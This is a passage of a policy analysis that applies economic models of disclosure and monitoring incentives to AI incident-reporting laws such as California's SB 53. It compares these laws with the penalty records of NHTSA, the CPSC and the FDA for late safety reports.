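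Write h for the harm a product does, π(h) for the firm's profit when customers know h, and E for an average. A firm that must disclose will test only if the cost of testing, k, satisfies

k ≤ E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

The right-hand side is the average profit after testing minus the profit when customers assume average harm. Testing is worth more if disclosure is voluntary, because the firm can avoid the worst outcomes by staying silent.

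Suppose a firm earns $16 million if customers know its product is safe, $4 million if they know it is dangerous, and $9 million if they assume average risk. Safe and dangerous products are equally likely. A test costs $2 million for half of all firms and far more than it could be worth for the rest. If firms must disclose their results, a tested product earns $10 million on average, only $1 million more than an untested one. That is less than the cost of a test, so no firm tests.

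If disclosure is voluntary, the firms with cheap tests use them. Those with good results publish them and the others say nothing, so a third of the silent firms are hiding a dangerous product. Customers adjust, and a silent firm's profit falls to about $7.1 million. A firm that tests now earns either $16 million or $7.1 million, about $11.6 million on average, which makes the test worth $4.4 million. (The figures assume a straight-line demand curve.)

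Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. This counts less against incident reporting than it may appear to, because the benefit of voluntary disclosure in their model is that customers get more good news, while an incident-reporting law is meant to produce bad news. In the example, no bad news comes out under either rule. The model also assumes that firms choose their precautions before they learn the risk, so they cannot use a test result to make the product safer. AI developers can, and the model omits this reason to test.

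That reason may still not be enough. Take a developer deciding whether to monitor its models for incidents, and suppose that:

- there is a 20% chance of an incident during the year;
- monitoring would find it, and early repair would save $2.5 million;
- the developer would report what it found, at a cost of $4 million in liability and lost business;
- without monitoring, the incident would come to light anyway with a probability of 25%, at the same cost of $4 million.

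The value of monitoring to the developer, before subtracting its cost, is 0.2 × (2.5 − 4 + 0.25 × 4), or minus $100,000. If the law punishes only firms that actually knew of an incident, the developer would refuse monitoring even if it were free.

A "should have known" standard lets the authority also penalise a firm that failed to look for incidents. With a $1 million penalty, this adds 0.2 × 0.25 × $1 million, or $50,000, to the expected cost of not monitoring, which is too little to make the firm monitor. A $3 million penalty would add $150,000, enough to justify monitoring that costs up to $50,000. A direct duty to monitor can have a larger effect because the penalty no longer depends on an incident happening and coming to light. If the authority has a 50% chance of catching a firm without monitoring and fines it $1 million, the expected cost of not monitoring rises by $500,000, and the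 firm would pay up to $400,000 for monitoring.

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) reached a related result for negligence law. Rules that require or assume a proper search for information lead firms to make one, while other rules can lead them to search too much or too little.

The American AI laws only partly fix the problem. The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois covers a developer that ignores the facts it has, but arguably not one that never collected them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and to follow those frameworks. This is a kind of duty to monitor, but the developer decides how demanding it is. Regulators who write such duties themselves tend to make them narrow. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of bicycle makers, who must test their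 brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

Even a good monitoring duty does not guarantee a report. The developer in the example would pay $4 million if it reported an incident. Silence would cost it, on average, 0.25 × ($4 million + $1 million), or $1.25 million. It would report only if the chance of detection were at least 80%. Monitoring raises that chance because it creates logs, and employees know what the logs contain. Polinsky and Shavell largely set this problem aside by assuming that the state can tell, at least some of the time, whether a firm has the information.

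Liability for harm also affects a firm's incentive to look for risks. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes however careful it was, a disclosure duty makes no difference and firms still gain from learning about risks. But this assumes full compensation, and a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Under negligence, a disclosure duty still discourages firms from looking, and internal findings can become evidence against them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that firms bury forensic findings for this reason, and expects the same with AI. In those cases, firms avoid creating or sharing knowledge because they fear liability for harm, and a penalty for late reporting would be at most an additional reason.

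### When penalties produce too many reports

Banks must report customers' suspicious transactions to the authorities, which can fine them for failing to do so. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argues that heavy fines can make these reports less informative. In the model, which an earlier version (Takáts, 2006) sets out in detail, a bank can pay to screen transactions for an imperfect signal of money laundering. The bank can file a report but cannot convey how strong its suspicion is. The government sees whether there is a report, then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank only if it proves laundering in a transaction the bank did not report, so the bank faces no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

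The bank therefore reports a transaction whenever

cost of a report ≤ chance that it is laundering × chance that the government finds out × fine

A high enough fine makes this true even for transactions that look innocent.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering, and a bank's screening classifies 90% of all transactions correctly. It flags 180, of which 90 are laundering. The other 820 include ten laundering transactions, a rate of 1.2%. The government investigates 82% of reported transactions and 2% of unreported ones. If a report costs $100 and the fine for unreported laundering is $200,000, the average fine from not reporting is $2,000 for a flagged transaction and about $49 for an unflagged one, so the bank reports only flagged transactions. If the fine rises to $1 million, the average for an unflagged transaction rises to about $244, and the bank reports everything.

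If the bank reports everything, its reports carry no information. The share of reports that concern laundering drops from 50% to 10%, and the government can only spread its effort evenly. It uncovers the truth about roughly 164 transactions in both cases, but it catches 74 launderers when the bank reports selectively and 16 when it reports everything, the same number as if the bank did no screening.

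Fines can also be too low. If screening costs $180 per transaction, the bank in this example screens and reports selectively only when the fine is between $110,000 and $410,000. Making reports cheaper lowers the upper limit, and charging banks a fee for each report would raise it. Takáts recommends such fees together with lower fines.

The American figures in the paper fit this account. Fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' suspicious-activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions, however, peaked in 1999 and then declined. The evidence is weak because prosecutors' priorities changed after the attacks of September 2001, and because a report can be useful without leading to a prosecution.

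A better test produced contrary evidence. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections with those of other banks over the same period. Inspections increased reporting, especially when the authority followed up with some intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This does not refute the theory, because inspections are not the same as very large fines, but it shows that pressure to report does not always produce low-quality reports. Even so, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues describe excessive reporting as a crucial shortcoming that money-laundering rules have to address.

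Over-reporting seems less likely under SB 53 than in banking, because a developer reports on itself while a bank reports on its customers. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) is a newer model of money-laundering enforcement. One of its conditions for truthful reporting is that a bank's report barely affects that bank's own investigation costs, because the authorities combine signals from many banks. But a developer that reports a loss of control should expect to be investigated itself.

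The expected penalty for silence is also small in California. If a doubtful event has a 1% chance of being reportable and a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $1,000, probably less than the cost of having a lawyer read the report. In the EU, the same event carries an expected penalty of €300,000 for a company with €10 billion in turnover, which faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If AI laws lead to over-reporting, it is more likely to happen in the EU. An AI office may cope with it better than a money-laundering unit, because few companies will report to the office and its staff can read the description in each report.

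### Predictions that data could refute

| Prediction | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms file more reports after penalties rise | Kaplow and Shavell; Takáts | Firms facing the higher penalty file no more than similar firms that do not face it |
| A smaller share of reports is useful once penalties are very high | Takáts | The share that leads to a repair, recall or investigation holds steady or rises |
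| Firms investigate less internally | Polinsky and Shavell | Firms maintain their spending on monitoring and keep finding most incidents before outsiders do |
| Penalties have little effect where detection is rare | Kaplow and Shavell | Reports of incidents known only inside a company rise as much as reports of public ones |

Researchers cannot test all four predictions with a simple count of reports. If higher penalties make firms report more of the incidents they know about but look for fewer, the two effects could cancel out and leave the total flat. Researchers would also need to know how each incident came to light. SB 53's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The answers would help test the last prediction if California's annual totals separated those cases, which the act does not require.

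If firms stay silent mainly when they expect nobody to find out, as the last prediction holds, the late-reporting cases an authority can bring will mostly involve incidents that became known in some other way, such as through an injury, a leak or a news story.

### Where the assumptions fit AI developers badly

All three models include only one authority, but from January 2027 a developer may have to report an incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office. A developer that reports to one of them has little to gain from hiding the incident from the others, since it has already accepted much of the harm from disclosure and the authorities may share information. Penalties can also accumulate. If discovery in one of the three states led to discovery in the others, a first offence could cost $3 million, and the developer with $2 million to gain from silence would report at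 a detection probability of 67%. However, reporting to more authorities also creates more potential liability, so having several authorities could either encourage or discourage reporting.

The models also assume that a firm can identify harm once it looks. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that pays for a test learns the exact risk. AI developers' searches are much less reliable. *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that the public record of AI misbehaviour is a known undercount, because developers' monitoring misses incidents and covers only part of what their systems do. A developer may therefore believe it has nothing to report, and a penalty for silence cannot make it report an incident that nobody has noticed.

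The least realistic assumption may be that looking for incidents has a fixed cost. Developers can use AI to read more logs than any human team could, and this is likely to become cheaper. They also monitor their systems for other reasons, such as catching intruders and fixing faults that annoy customers, and would lose those benefits if they stopped. Large developers therefore seem unlikely to stop monitoring altogether because of a $1 million penalty. They could more easily narrow what they investigate after an alert, or have lawyers direct the inquiry so that less of it is written down, and neither change would show up in a monitoring budget.

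## Penalty records: late defect reports on cars and consumer products

Two American agencies have published enough about their penalties to check whether late-reporting cases mostly concern defects that were discovered by some means other than the company's report, and to estimate how much of the penalty money came from reporting charges. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and the CPSC, the agency in the Spectrum Brands case, regulates most household products.

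### What NHTSA charged manufacturers with

NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Settlement Amounts* lists the penalties the agency collected in fiscal years 1999 to 2013, and NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Settlements* continues the list to 2024. Each entry gives the company, the charge and the amount received. The most common charge in the large cases is an "untimely recall", which means a late defect report, because a recall formally begins when the manufacturer reports the defect to NHTSA.

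The table below covers every listed settlement totalling at least $1 million, plus Ford's 2024 settlement, which is not yet on the list. It leaves out penalties over crash reports from automated vehicles, which come under a separate order. The "paid" column adds up instalments and, for Ford, shows the cash due.

| Charge | Settlements | Announced | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late defect report only | 13 | $345 million | $165 million |
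| Late defect report, plus other late, missing or inaccurate reports or notices | 12 | $648 million | $254 million |
| Missing data on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and similar matters | 4 | $146 million | $145 million |
| Reporting charges combined with inadequate repairs or the sale of defective or uncertified products | 3 | $108 million | $72 million |
| Sale of non-compliant vehicles, with no reporting charge | 0 | $0 | $0 |
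| Total (rounded) | 32 | $1,247 million | $637 million |

The first three rows contain 29 of the 32 settlements and 89% of the money paid. The only large mixed case was the July 2015 settlement with Fiat Chrysler. According to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Announces Record Setting Civil Penalty in Consent Order With Chrysler*, NHTSA reached the $105 million total by adding three maximum penalties of $35 million, one of them for inadequate repairs. If two-thirds of Fiat Chrysler's cash payment is counted as penalties for reporting violations, the 89% share rises to 96%. Inaccurate information is never the only charge in a large case but accompanies late recalls, as with Hyundai and Kia in 2020.

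Smaller cases were less often about reporting. In fiscal years 2014 to 2024, NHTSA collected money under 41 settlements of all sizes, and 14 of them, about a third, rested mainly on something other than reporting. Most of these 14 involved dealers that sold recalled cars without repairing them, or firms that broke the rules on imported vehicles. Together they brought in about $945,000, which was almost none of the total collected.

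The result is largely due to the statute, which gives NHTSA few other charges to bring over a defective car unless the car also breaks a federal safety standard. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, the agency settled five cases over late recalls of vehicles that broke a standard, including cases against Ford, Isuzu and General Motors. It settled three more against bus or trailer manufacturers for making and selling such vehicles or equipment. The settlements were small, from $3,500 to $150,000. Eight cases do not establish much, but they are among the few in which NHTSA had a real choice of charge, and it charged the big carmakers with late recalls.

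The table omits a $525 million civil penalty that NHTSA announced in January 2025 against Hino Motors, a truck maker, for falsifying fuel-consumption and other engine data. The sum also covers claims by the environmental and customs agencies, and the published list excludes fuel-economy penalties. The penalty is close to the total that NHTSA had collected in large safety settlements since 1999. If the whole amount went into the table, the first three rows would hold just under half of the money.

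### Headline totals and cash

Only about half of the $1.25 billion in the table is money that companies paid or owed immediately. The rest is mainly deferred penalties and money that companies agreed to spend on their own compliance, plus a debt that Takata never paid.

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made air bag inflators that could explode and throw metal at people in the car. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Imposes Largest Civil Penalty in NHTSA's History on Takata* (2015) reported seven deaths and nearly 100 injuries in the United States. The company admitted that it had known of a defect and failed to issue a timely recall. NHTSA also found that Takata had given it selective, incomplete or inaccurate data since at least 2009. The consent order set a $200 million penalty, with $70 million due in cash and $130 million deferred. It also required Takata to phase out the suspect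 propellant, ammonium nitrate.

The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected to the deferred $130 million, arguing in its *CAS Statement on Takata Consent Decree and Fine* (2015) that it would never come due if Takata merely did what it should have done in 2009. The order's terms were stricter than that suggests. According to a NHTSA fact sheet, any further violation reported by Takata's independent monitor would make the deferred sum payable.

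Takata paid only $20 million of the cash it owed, in two equal instalments, before going bankrupt. Its estate paid NHTSA another $188,567 in four distributions. The agency received about $20.2 million in total, which was a tenth of the announced penalty and less than a third of what Honda paid for missing reports.

Later consent orders state the division more clearly.

| Settlement | Announced | Cash due | Deferred penalty | Compliance spending |
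|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takata, 2015 | $200 million | $70 million | $130 million | None counted |
| Daimler Trucks, 2020 | $30 million | $10 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Volvo Group, 2023 | $130 million | $65 million | $45 million | $20 million |
| Ford, 2024 | $165 million | $65 million | $55 million | $45 million |

The Daimler figures come from FreightWaves' *Feds fine Daimler Trucks $30M for slow recall reporting*, which notes that the company might never have to pay the deferred half. Ford and Volvo Group owed the same amount in cash. Ford's total penalty is 27% larger entirely because of the deferred portion and money that Ford will spend on itself.

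Volvo Group, which makes heavy trucks and buses and is separate from Volvo Cars, reached a settlement with NHTSA over reporting failures. NHTSA found that the company had recalled vehicles late, failed to notify owners and failed to report deaths and injuries. The settlement also lists inaccurate defect reports, missing quarterly recall updates and missing field reports, which are accounts of faults from dealers and staff.

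Ford's case was narrower. NHTSA said the company was slow to recall vehicles with defective rear-view cameras and gave incomplete information about its recalls. Motor1 reports that part of the compliance money will pay for a laboratory to test camera components. Ford must also re-examine every recall of the previous three years and file new ones where the old ones covered too few cars. The case is the best evidence in the vehicle record that lateness can bring a large penalty without a disaster, since NHTSA's announcement does not connect the defect with any death or injury.

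### Missing reports of deaths: Honda and Fiat Chrysler

Most of the settlements in the table concern a company that knew about a defect and was slow to announce it. Honda's settlement concerns a simpler duty that is closer to reporting an AI incident. Since 2003, large carmakers have had to send NHTSA quarterly "early warning" data, which include every claim or notice that blames a vehicle for a death or injury. Receiving the claim triggers the duty, so nobody has to decide whether the car was at fault.

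Between July 2003 and June 2014, Honda left out 1,729 such claims. It reported 1,114, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*, so NHTSA received about 39% of the claims it should have. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Honda explained that staff had not entered the date a claim arrived, that coding errors dropped other claims, and that the company had read the word "notice" too narrowly. Honda had also left out certain warranty claims and customer campaigns.

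The order contains no accusation that Honda hid the claims on purpose. Honda paid $35 million for the unreported deaths and injuries and another $35 million for the warranty data. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) gives $35 million as the legal cap for each series of violations, so Honda paid the maximum twice. The case took less than two months from NHTSA's formal demand for information on 3 November 2014 to the settlement on 29 December, while the government's suit against Spectrum took almost four years.

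Eight of the unreported incidents involved ruptured Takata air bags (Nawaguna, 2015, *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths*). Complete reports would have given NHTSA eight more cases to compare while it was still working out what was wrong with the inflators, though it might not have connected them.

Fiat Chrysler's failure was similar. It had under-reported since 2003, and its computer system had not kept up with changes in its brand names, according to AutoInformed's *US DOT Fines Fiat Chrysler $70 Million more*. The company found the problem while investigating a discrepancy in its data and told NHTSA in September 2015, when it was already under supervision because of the July settlement. In December it agreed to pay $70 million on top of the earlier penalty. The Los Angeles Times' *Fiat Chrysler to pay $70 million fine to U.S. government* (2015) put the company's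 total for the year at $140 million in cash, plus $35 million that depended on its later conduct.

Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, firms that come forward should pay smaller penalties. Fiat Chrysler itself gave NHTSA the information but paid $70 million, the same as Honda, so there is no clear sign of a discount. However, its disclosure was not entirely voluntary, because the discrepancy had already prompted the inquiry.

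These two cases show how easy it is to prove late reporting when a document triggers the duty to report. NHTSA did not have to prove what caused any of the 1,729 deaths and injuries, or even that they had happened. An AI developer could easily make Honda's mistake, for instance by failing to pass a hospital's complaint to the people who file reports. California would find it much harder to penalize that mistake, because most of SB 53's reporting triggers require actual harm.

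### Consumer products: many reports and few penalties

The CPSC's penalties depend on reporting almost as heavily as NHTSA's do. In a statement the CPSC published in 2016, Chairman Elliot Kaye and another commissioner wrote that most of the agency's civil penalties came from timeliness cases, in which a firm had not told the agency promptly about a possible hazard. To show how rare penalties were, they noted that firms had filed about 5,300 reports over ten years and the agency had imposed 120 penalties. Almost 40% of the penalties concerned garments with drawstrings, and many of these were small and imposed on small firms. That leaves about 72 other penalties, or one for every 74 reports.

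These figures show that an agency can receive more than 500 reports a year and bring roughly seven substantial cases. The 1.4% ratio is not the chance of being punished for lateness, because most of the 5,300 reports were presumably on time and the total excludes firms that never reported.

The penalties were also small for years. The cap was $1.825 million for a related series of violations until Congress raised it to $15 million in a 2008 law. The new cap took effect in August 2009, but most settlements up to 2013 concerned earlier conduct, so the old cap still applied to them. Inflation adjustments raised the maximum to $16.025 million and, in 2021, to $17.15 million. The maximum for a single violation is now $120,000, up from $8,000 before the 2008 law.

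A 2018 review by the law firm Arnold & Porter gives the settlements over late reports as the higher cap came into use.

| Fiscal year | Settlements | Total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6 | $7.1 million | $0.7 million |
| 2014 | 4 | $5.2 million | $0.7 million |
| 2015 | 9 | $24.4 million | $3.0 million |
| 2016 | 5 | $31.3 million | $4.5 million |
| 2017 | 4 | $19.9 million | $4.9 million |

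The number of cases barely changed, but the median settlement rose about sevenfold in four years, after Congress had multiplied the cap by eight. This suggests that the legal maximum influences the typical settlement more than anything about the defects does, although Kaye had also told staff to seek higher penalties where the facts justified them. The 2013 figures are the closest guide to California, because its maximum of $1 million is nearer to the old cap. The median that year was 38% of the old cap, and the same proportion of SB 53's maximum would be about $380,000.

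In 2016, Gree agreed to pay a $15.45 million civil penalty, the largest the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had obtained for a single recall at the time. The company had sold about 2.5 million dehumidifiers that could overheat and catch fire. It began receiving reports of smoke and fires in July 2012 and changed the design without promptly telling the CPSC. The penalty also covered two charges unrelated to late reporting: misleading CPSC staff and using a safety-certification mark without permission.

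HSN, a shopping channel, paid a $16 million penalty in November 2023 over two handheld clothes steamers that could spray or leak hot water. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC's 2024 Year in Review* says that the company received reports of serious and permanent injuries between 2012 and 2019, and that the recall came in May 2021. The CPSC's penalties exceeded $52 million in fiscal year 2023, up 64% on the year before. But from October 2023 to the end of 2024 it penalised only two companies, HSN and Bestar, a maker of wall beds.

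Companies that go to court pay smaller penalties than those that settle out of court. Spectrum paid 5.4% of the cap for its late report. Michaels Stores, a craft retailer, settled for $1.5 million in 2018 after nearly three years of litigation over glass vases that had cut nine customers. That is about half the median for out-of-court settlements between 2013 and 2017. Part of the gap reflects the hazard, since both products were less dangerous than a dehumidifier that catches fire. The rest may be what companies pay to avoid years of legal fees and the release of their internal emails.

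### Did the injury come first?

In the consumer-product cases with enough published detail, injuries, complaints or a recall came before the penalty case. This suggests that the agencies acted because of harm rather than lateness. If lateness were the real reason, they would probably find late reports by checking dates, whatever the consequences of the delay.

| Company and year of penalty | What the agency says the company had heard of | Civil penalty |
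|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2018 | About 190 fires, one death, 13 burn injuries | $27.25 million for three recalls |
| HSN, 2023 | Leaks of hot water, some causing permanent injury | $16 million |
| Bestar, 2024 | 35 incidents, 15 injuries, one death | $16.025 million |
| Daikin, 2026 | More than a dozen fires, one smoke-inhalation injury | $8.5 million |
| Johnson Health Tech, 2026 | Hundreds of incidents, dozens of injuries | $16.875 million |

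Injuries preceded the charge in every case. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the agency considers harm as well as lateness, because the agency uses incident reports to prove what the company knew and when. A late-reporting case without incidents would be hard to bring even if the agency cared only about missed deadlines.

According to LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026), the CPSC now says it will review every recall, typically to check whether the company reported late. It used to look less closely at "Fast Track" recalls, in which a company acts quickly and voluntarily. HSN settled about two and a half years after its recall. Shimano, a maker of bicycle parts, took about as long. It recalled its cranksets in September 2023 and agreed to pay $11.5 million in March 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc.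 Agree to Settle* (2026).

NHTSA's file numbers show the same pattern. Of the 31 settlements in the first table that come from its lists, at least 20 carry a recall number or the prefix for a query about the timing or adequacy of a recall. Eight others, including Honda's, began as audits of a company's reporting. Only Takata's carries the prefix for an engineering analysis, an investigation of a suspected defect. Earlier events prompted the audits too. According to WVPE's *Honda Fined $70 Million Underreporting Deaths and Injuries*, the Center for Auto Safety accused Honda in an open letter in October 2014, a few weeks before NHTSA demanded answers. Insurance Journal's *Daimler to Pay $30M Penalty to End Delayed Truck Safety Recall Probe* (2021) dates NHTSA's inquiry into Daimler to April 2018. The five recalls at issue have 2017 and 2018 numbers.

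Usually a product hurts people or breaks, the company eventually recalls it, and the agency then asks why the recall took so long. Lateness is the charge in nearly all of these cases and accounts for nearly all of the penalty money, but the harm and the recall are usually what prompt the investigation. The economic models' prediction holds up fairly well, though Honda's clerical failures show that an outsider's suspicions can also start a case.

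This pattern may not carry over to AI. A recall gives the regulator a list of companies to check and a date to work back from, and the AI incident laws have no equivalent. The nearest substitute is the incident report. SB 53 requires the report to give the date of the incident, so California's Office of Emergency Services could check every report for lateness, as the CPSC does with every recall. That would catch developers that report late, but not those that never report. It would also make a developer that has already missed its deadline more reluctant to report, unless the penalty for not reporting were clearly worse.

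Royal Sovereign, an importer of portable air conditioners linked to several fires and a death, pleaded guilty in August 2025 to wilfully failing to report, according to Crowell & Moring's *When Silence Speaks* (2025). It also accepted a $16.025 million civil penalty. The government suspended all but $100,000 of it because the company was defunct and could not pay. Buchalter (2026) reports an $8 million criminal fine in what appears to be the same case, though the company seems unlikely to pay much of that either.

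### Hindsight and unpredictable amounts

When the CPSC began using its higher penalty cap, companies and two of the five commissioners objected that the agency's staff judged companies in hindsight. A company might look at a handful of complaints and reasonably decide that the problem was minor. If somebody was badly hurt two years later, staff would treat those early complaints as an obvious warning. The critics also objected that nobody could predict the size of a penalty, because products that had caused few injuries drew penalties about as large as products that had caused many.

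Kaye and his colleague rejected the first complaint outright. They said that staff set out in their case letters what the firm knew at each step, and that firms themselves rely on hindsight when they argue for a lower penalty on the grounds that few people were hurt. In their view, a company should not benefit from luck, so the penalty should depend more on the risk than on the number of injuries.

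They were less convincing about the amounts. They argued that two cases are rarely alike across all the statutory factors, and that industry groups had opposed a formula in 2010. They also blamed confidentiality. The law restricts what the agency can disclose about a company's report, and companies insist on that protection and then complain that the agency doesn't explain itself. Congress added the restriction in 1981 to encourage firms to report. Reports fell by 20% the following year, which is only one year's figure but counts against the idea that confidentiality encourages reporting.

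The evidence mostly supports the commissioners on hindsight where delays were long. Spectrum had more than 1,000 complaints on file at the end of 2010 but did not report until 2012, which was clearly late even without hindsight. The evidence is less clear for shorter delays. In the Michaels case, the government first alleged that the company had not properly informed the agency until February 2012. It later accepted that an initial report in February 2010 had been enough, which removed two years from the alleged delay. That two-year error about when a report arrived gives companies some reason to worry about how the government decides when a report was due.

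After a penalty of $15.8 million, one commissioner complained that the agency had no consistent method for setting penalty amounts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$15.8 Million Penalty for Product Safety Violation Highlights Disagreements Within CPSC* reports the objection that the sum was near the maximum although nobody had died and it was the company's first offence. By 2026 the agency's own leader largely agreed with the critics. In *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on Daikin's $8.5 Million Civil Penalty*, Feldman (2026) conceded that "similar cases produced markedly different outcomes with little explanation" and that this had weakened deterrence.

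The cap causes part of the trouble. HSN and Bestar each paid about 93% of the $17.15 million maximum, and Johnson Health Tech paid 98%. Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance* counts at least five penalties above $15 million since 2023. With so many penalties just below the cap, a terrible case draws about the same amount as a bad one. SB 53's cap is far lower, so California prosecutors will have even less room to raise penalties in cases they consider serious. Penalties would then be easy to predict, since every large developer would expect to pay about $1 million.

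### Both agencies in 2026

NHTSA's staff fell by more than a quarter, from 772 to 555, as employees accepted payments to leave, according to Burnett's *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, Insurance Journal reported in *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's chief counsel from 2017 to 2021, became the agency's administrator in September 2025.

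Its policy has also turned towards deregulation. In January 2026 it asked for comments on "vestigial" safety standards that may no longer serve a purpose, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Removing these standards would not change the duty to report defects, because the statute imposes that duty. Late-reporting cases could then become a larger share of all cases, since there would be fewer standards to break.

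It is too early to tell how the staff cuts have affected penalties. The Ford inquiry opened in August 2021 and took three years to produce a settlement, so if a smaller staff opens fewer cases in 2026, the drop in settlements would appear only around 2029. Leadership changes seem to matter less. NHTSA reached its settlements with Hyundai, Kia, Volvo Group and Ford between January 2017 and September 2025, when it had a Senate-confirmed administrator for only five months, according to Foley & Lardner.

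The CPSC went through a greater upheaval, losing four of its five commissioners in 2025. President Trump removed the three Democrats in May, and one of the two Republicans resigned in August, leaving only Peter Feldman, the acting chairman. Before the resignation, the two Republicans had voted to delegate almost all of the commission's authority to the chairman. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions* notes that no court had yet ruled on whether this was legal. Feldman's term ended in October 2026, and he may stay for up to a year without a new appointment.

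Penalties fell at first and then recovered, with two settlements in fiscal year 2025 and at least four in fiscal year 2026. Shimano, Daikin and Johnson Health Tech account for $36.9 million of the 2026 total, more than the CPSC collected over late reports in any year from 2013 to 2017. The agency therefore kept penalizing late reporting despite a change of government, hostility to the previous leadership's methods and the loss of four commissioners. Such cases suit an agency with few staff because most of the evidence comes from the company's own complaint files.

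The CPSC may have changed which companies it targets. Its January statement of priorities (CPSC, 2026) included levelling the playing field for American businesses, and all three of those companies have parents in Japan or Taiwan. Feldman (2026) pointed out in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* that Johnson's treadmills came from China and Vietnam. Three cases are too few to show a preference, particularly as foreign firms make so many of the products Americans buy. Feldman justified the severity by citing Johnson's and Daikin's earlier violations of the reporting rules.

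The agency has also prepared for more enforcement. The CPSC (2026) named Colette Devine as its chief enforcement officer in September. A month later, according to the CPSC, its inspector general credited the leadership with creating a centre to identify unsafe products and target illegal shipments, but still listed resource management as a challenge. In a speech on 28 October, Feldman emphasised criminal cases involving trade fraud and dangerous products (CPSC, 2026). Trade fraud cases do not depend on reporting deadlines, so if they take up more of the agency's limited staff, late reports could become a smaller part of its work even while the penalties for them stay high.

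## Penalty records: medicine, data breaches and securities

NHTSA and the CPSC mostly charge companies with reporting late, but their statutes give them few other charges to bring over a defective product. Regulators of medicine, personal data and securities also enforce reporting deadlines, and several can punish the underlying conduct too. Their penalty records help to show whether regulators rely on late-reporting charges because lateness is easy to prove or because they have few other options.

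### Medical devices: small civil penalties, huge criminal ones

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device makers to report within 30 days of learning of information that "reasonably suggests" one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This trigger is much wider than SB 53's because it covers near misses and does not require proof of what caused an injury.

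The civil penalties are small. eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* lists maximums of $35,466 per violation and $2,364,503 per proceeding as of August 2026, so a company reaches the per-proceeding cap at 67 unfiled reports. The statute also allows a penalty for a reporting failure only if it was a "significant or knowing departure" from the rules or a risk to public health, so a company that lost one report through a clerical error would probably owe nothing.

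The case of TMJ Implants, which made artificial jaw joints, shows how much work even a small civil penalty can take. According to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Final Decision on Review of Administrative Law Judge Decision* (2008), the company did not report 17 serious injuries that it learned of in 2002 and 2003. The FDA began proceedings in July 2005. An administrative law judge refused to decide the case without a hearing, because the parties disputed the facts of some injuries and whether the decision not to report them had been reasonable. After hearing witnesses, the judge imposed penalties of $10,000 per report on each of three parties: the company, its president and its regulatory affairs manager. In March 2008 the board upheld the penalties against the company and its president, $340,000 in total, and cancelled the manager's.

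The FDA therefore spent almost three years on a case worth less than half the median CPSC settlement of 2013. It had the advantage of already knowing about nine of the 17 injuries from voluntary reports, so it could see that the company had stayed silent. But the judge, unlike the court in Spectrum, could not settle the dispute over the trigger without a hearing.

Prosecutors have a much stronger charge, because the law treats a device as misbranded if the company has not filed a required report about it, and shipping a misbranded device is a crime. A missing report can therefore make every later sale an offence. The device law's own fines are low. An older text of the U.S. Code's *21 U.S.C. § 333. Penalties* lists $1,000, or $10,000 if the offender meant to defraud or mislead. But federal criminal law also allows a fine of twice the gain or loss from the offence, which can be far more.

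| Company and year of sentence | What it failed to report | What else the government charged or claimed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endovascular Technologies, 2003 | 2,628 malfunctions, injuries and deaths | A false statement to an inspector; causing public health programmes to pay for misbranded devices | $92.4 million |
| Guidant, 2011 | A safety correction to a line of defibrillators | A false and misleading report about another model | $296 million |
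| Olympus, 2018 | One group of infections, and new information about two others | Nothing else | $85 million |

Olympus comes closest to a pure late-reporting case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes*, the company failed to file one initial report and two follow-up reports about infections in some 30 hospital patients in the Netherlands and France. It kept shipping the endoscopes to American customers for about two years, earning roughly $40 million in revenue. The company was fined $80 million and forfeited another $5 million. Civil penalties for three missing reports would total at most about $106,000, even at 2026 rates. The executive responsible for reporting also pleaded guilty and received a year's probation and a $5,000 fine, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Adverse-Event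 Reporting Failure Leads To Guilty Plea For Olympus, Exec*.

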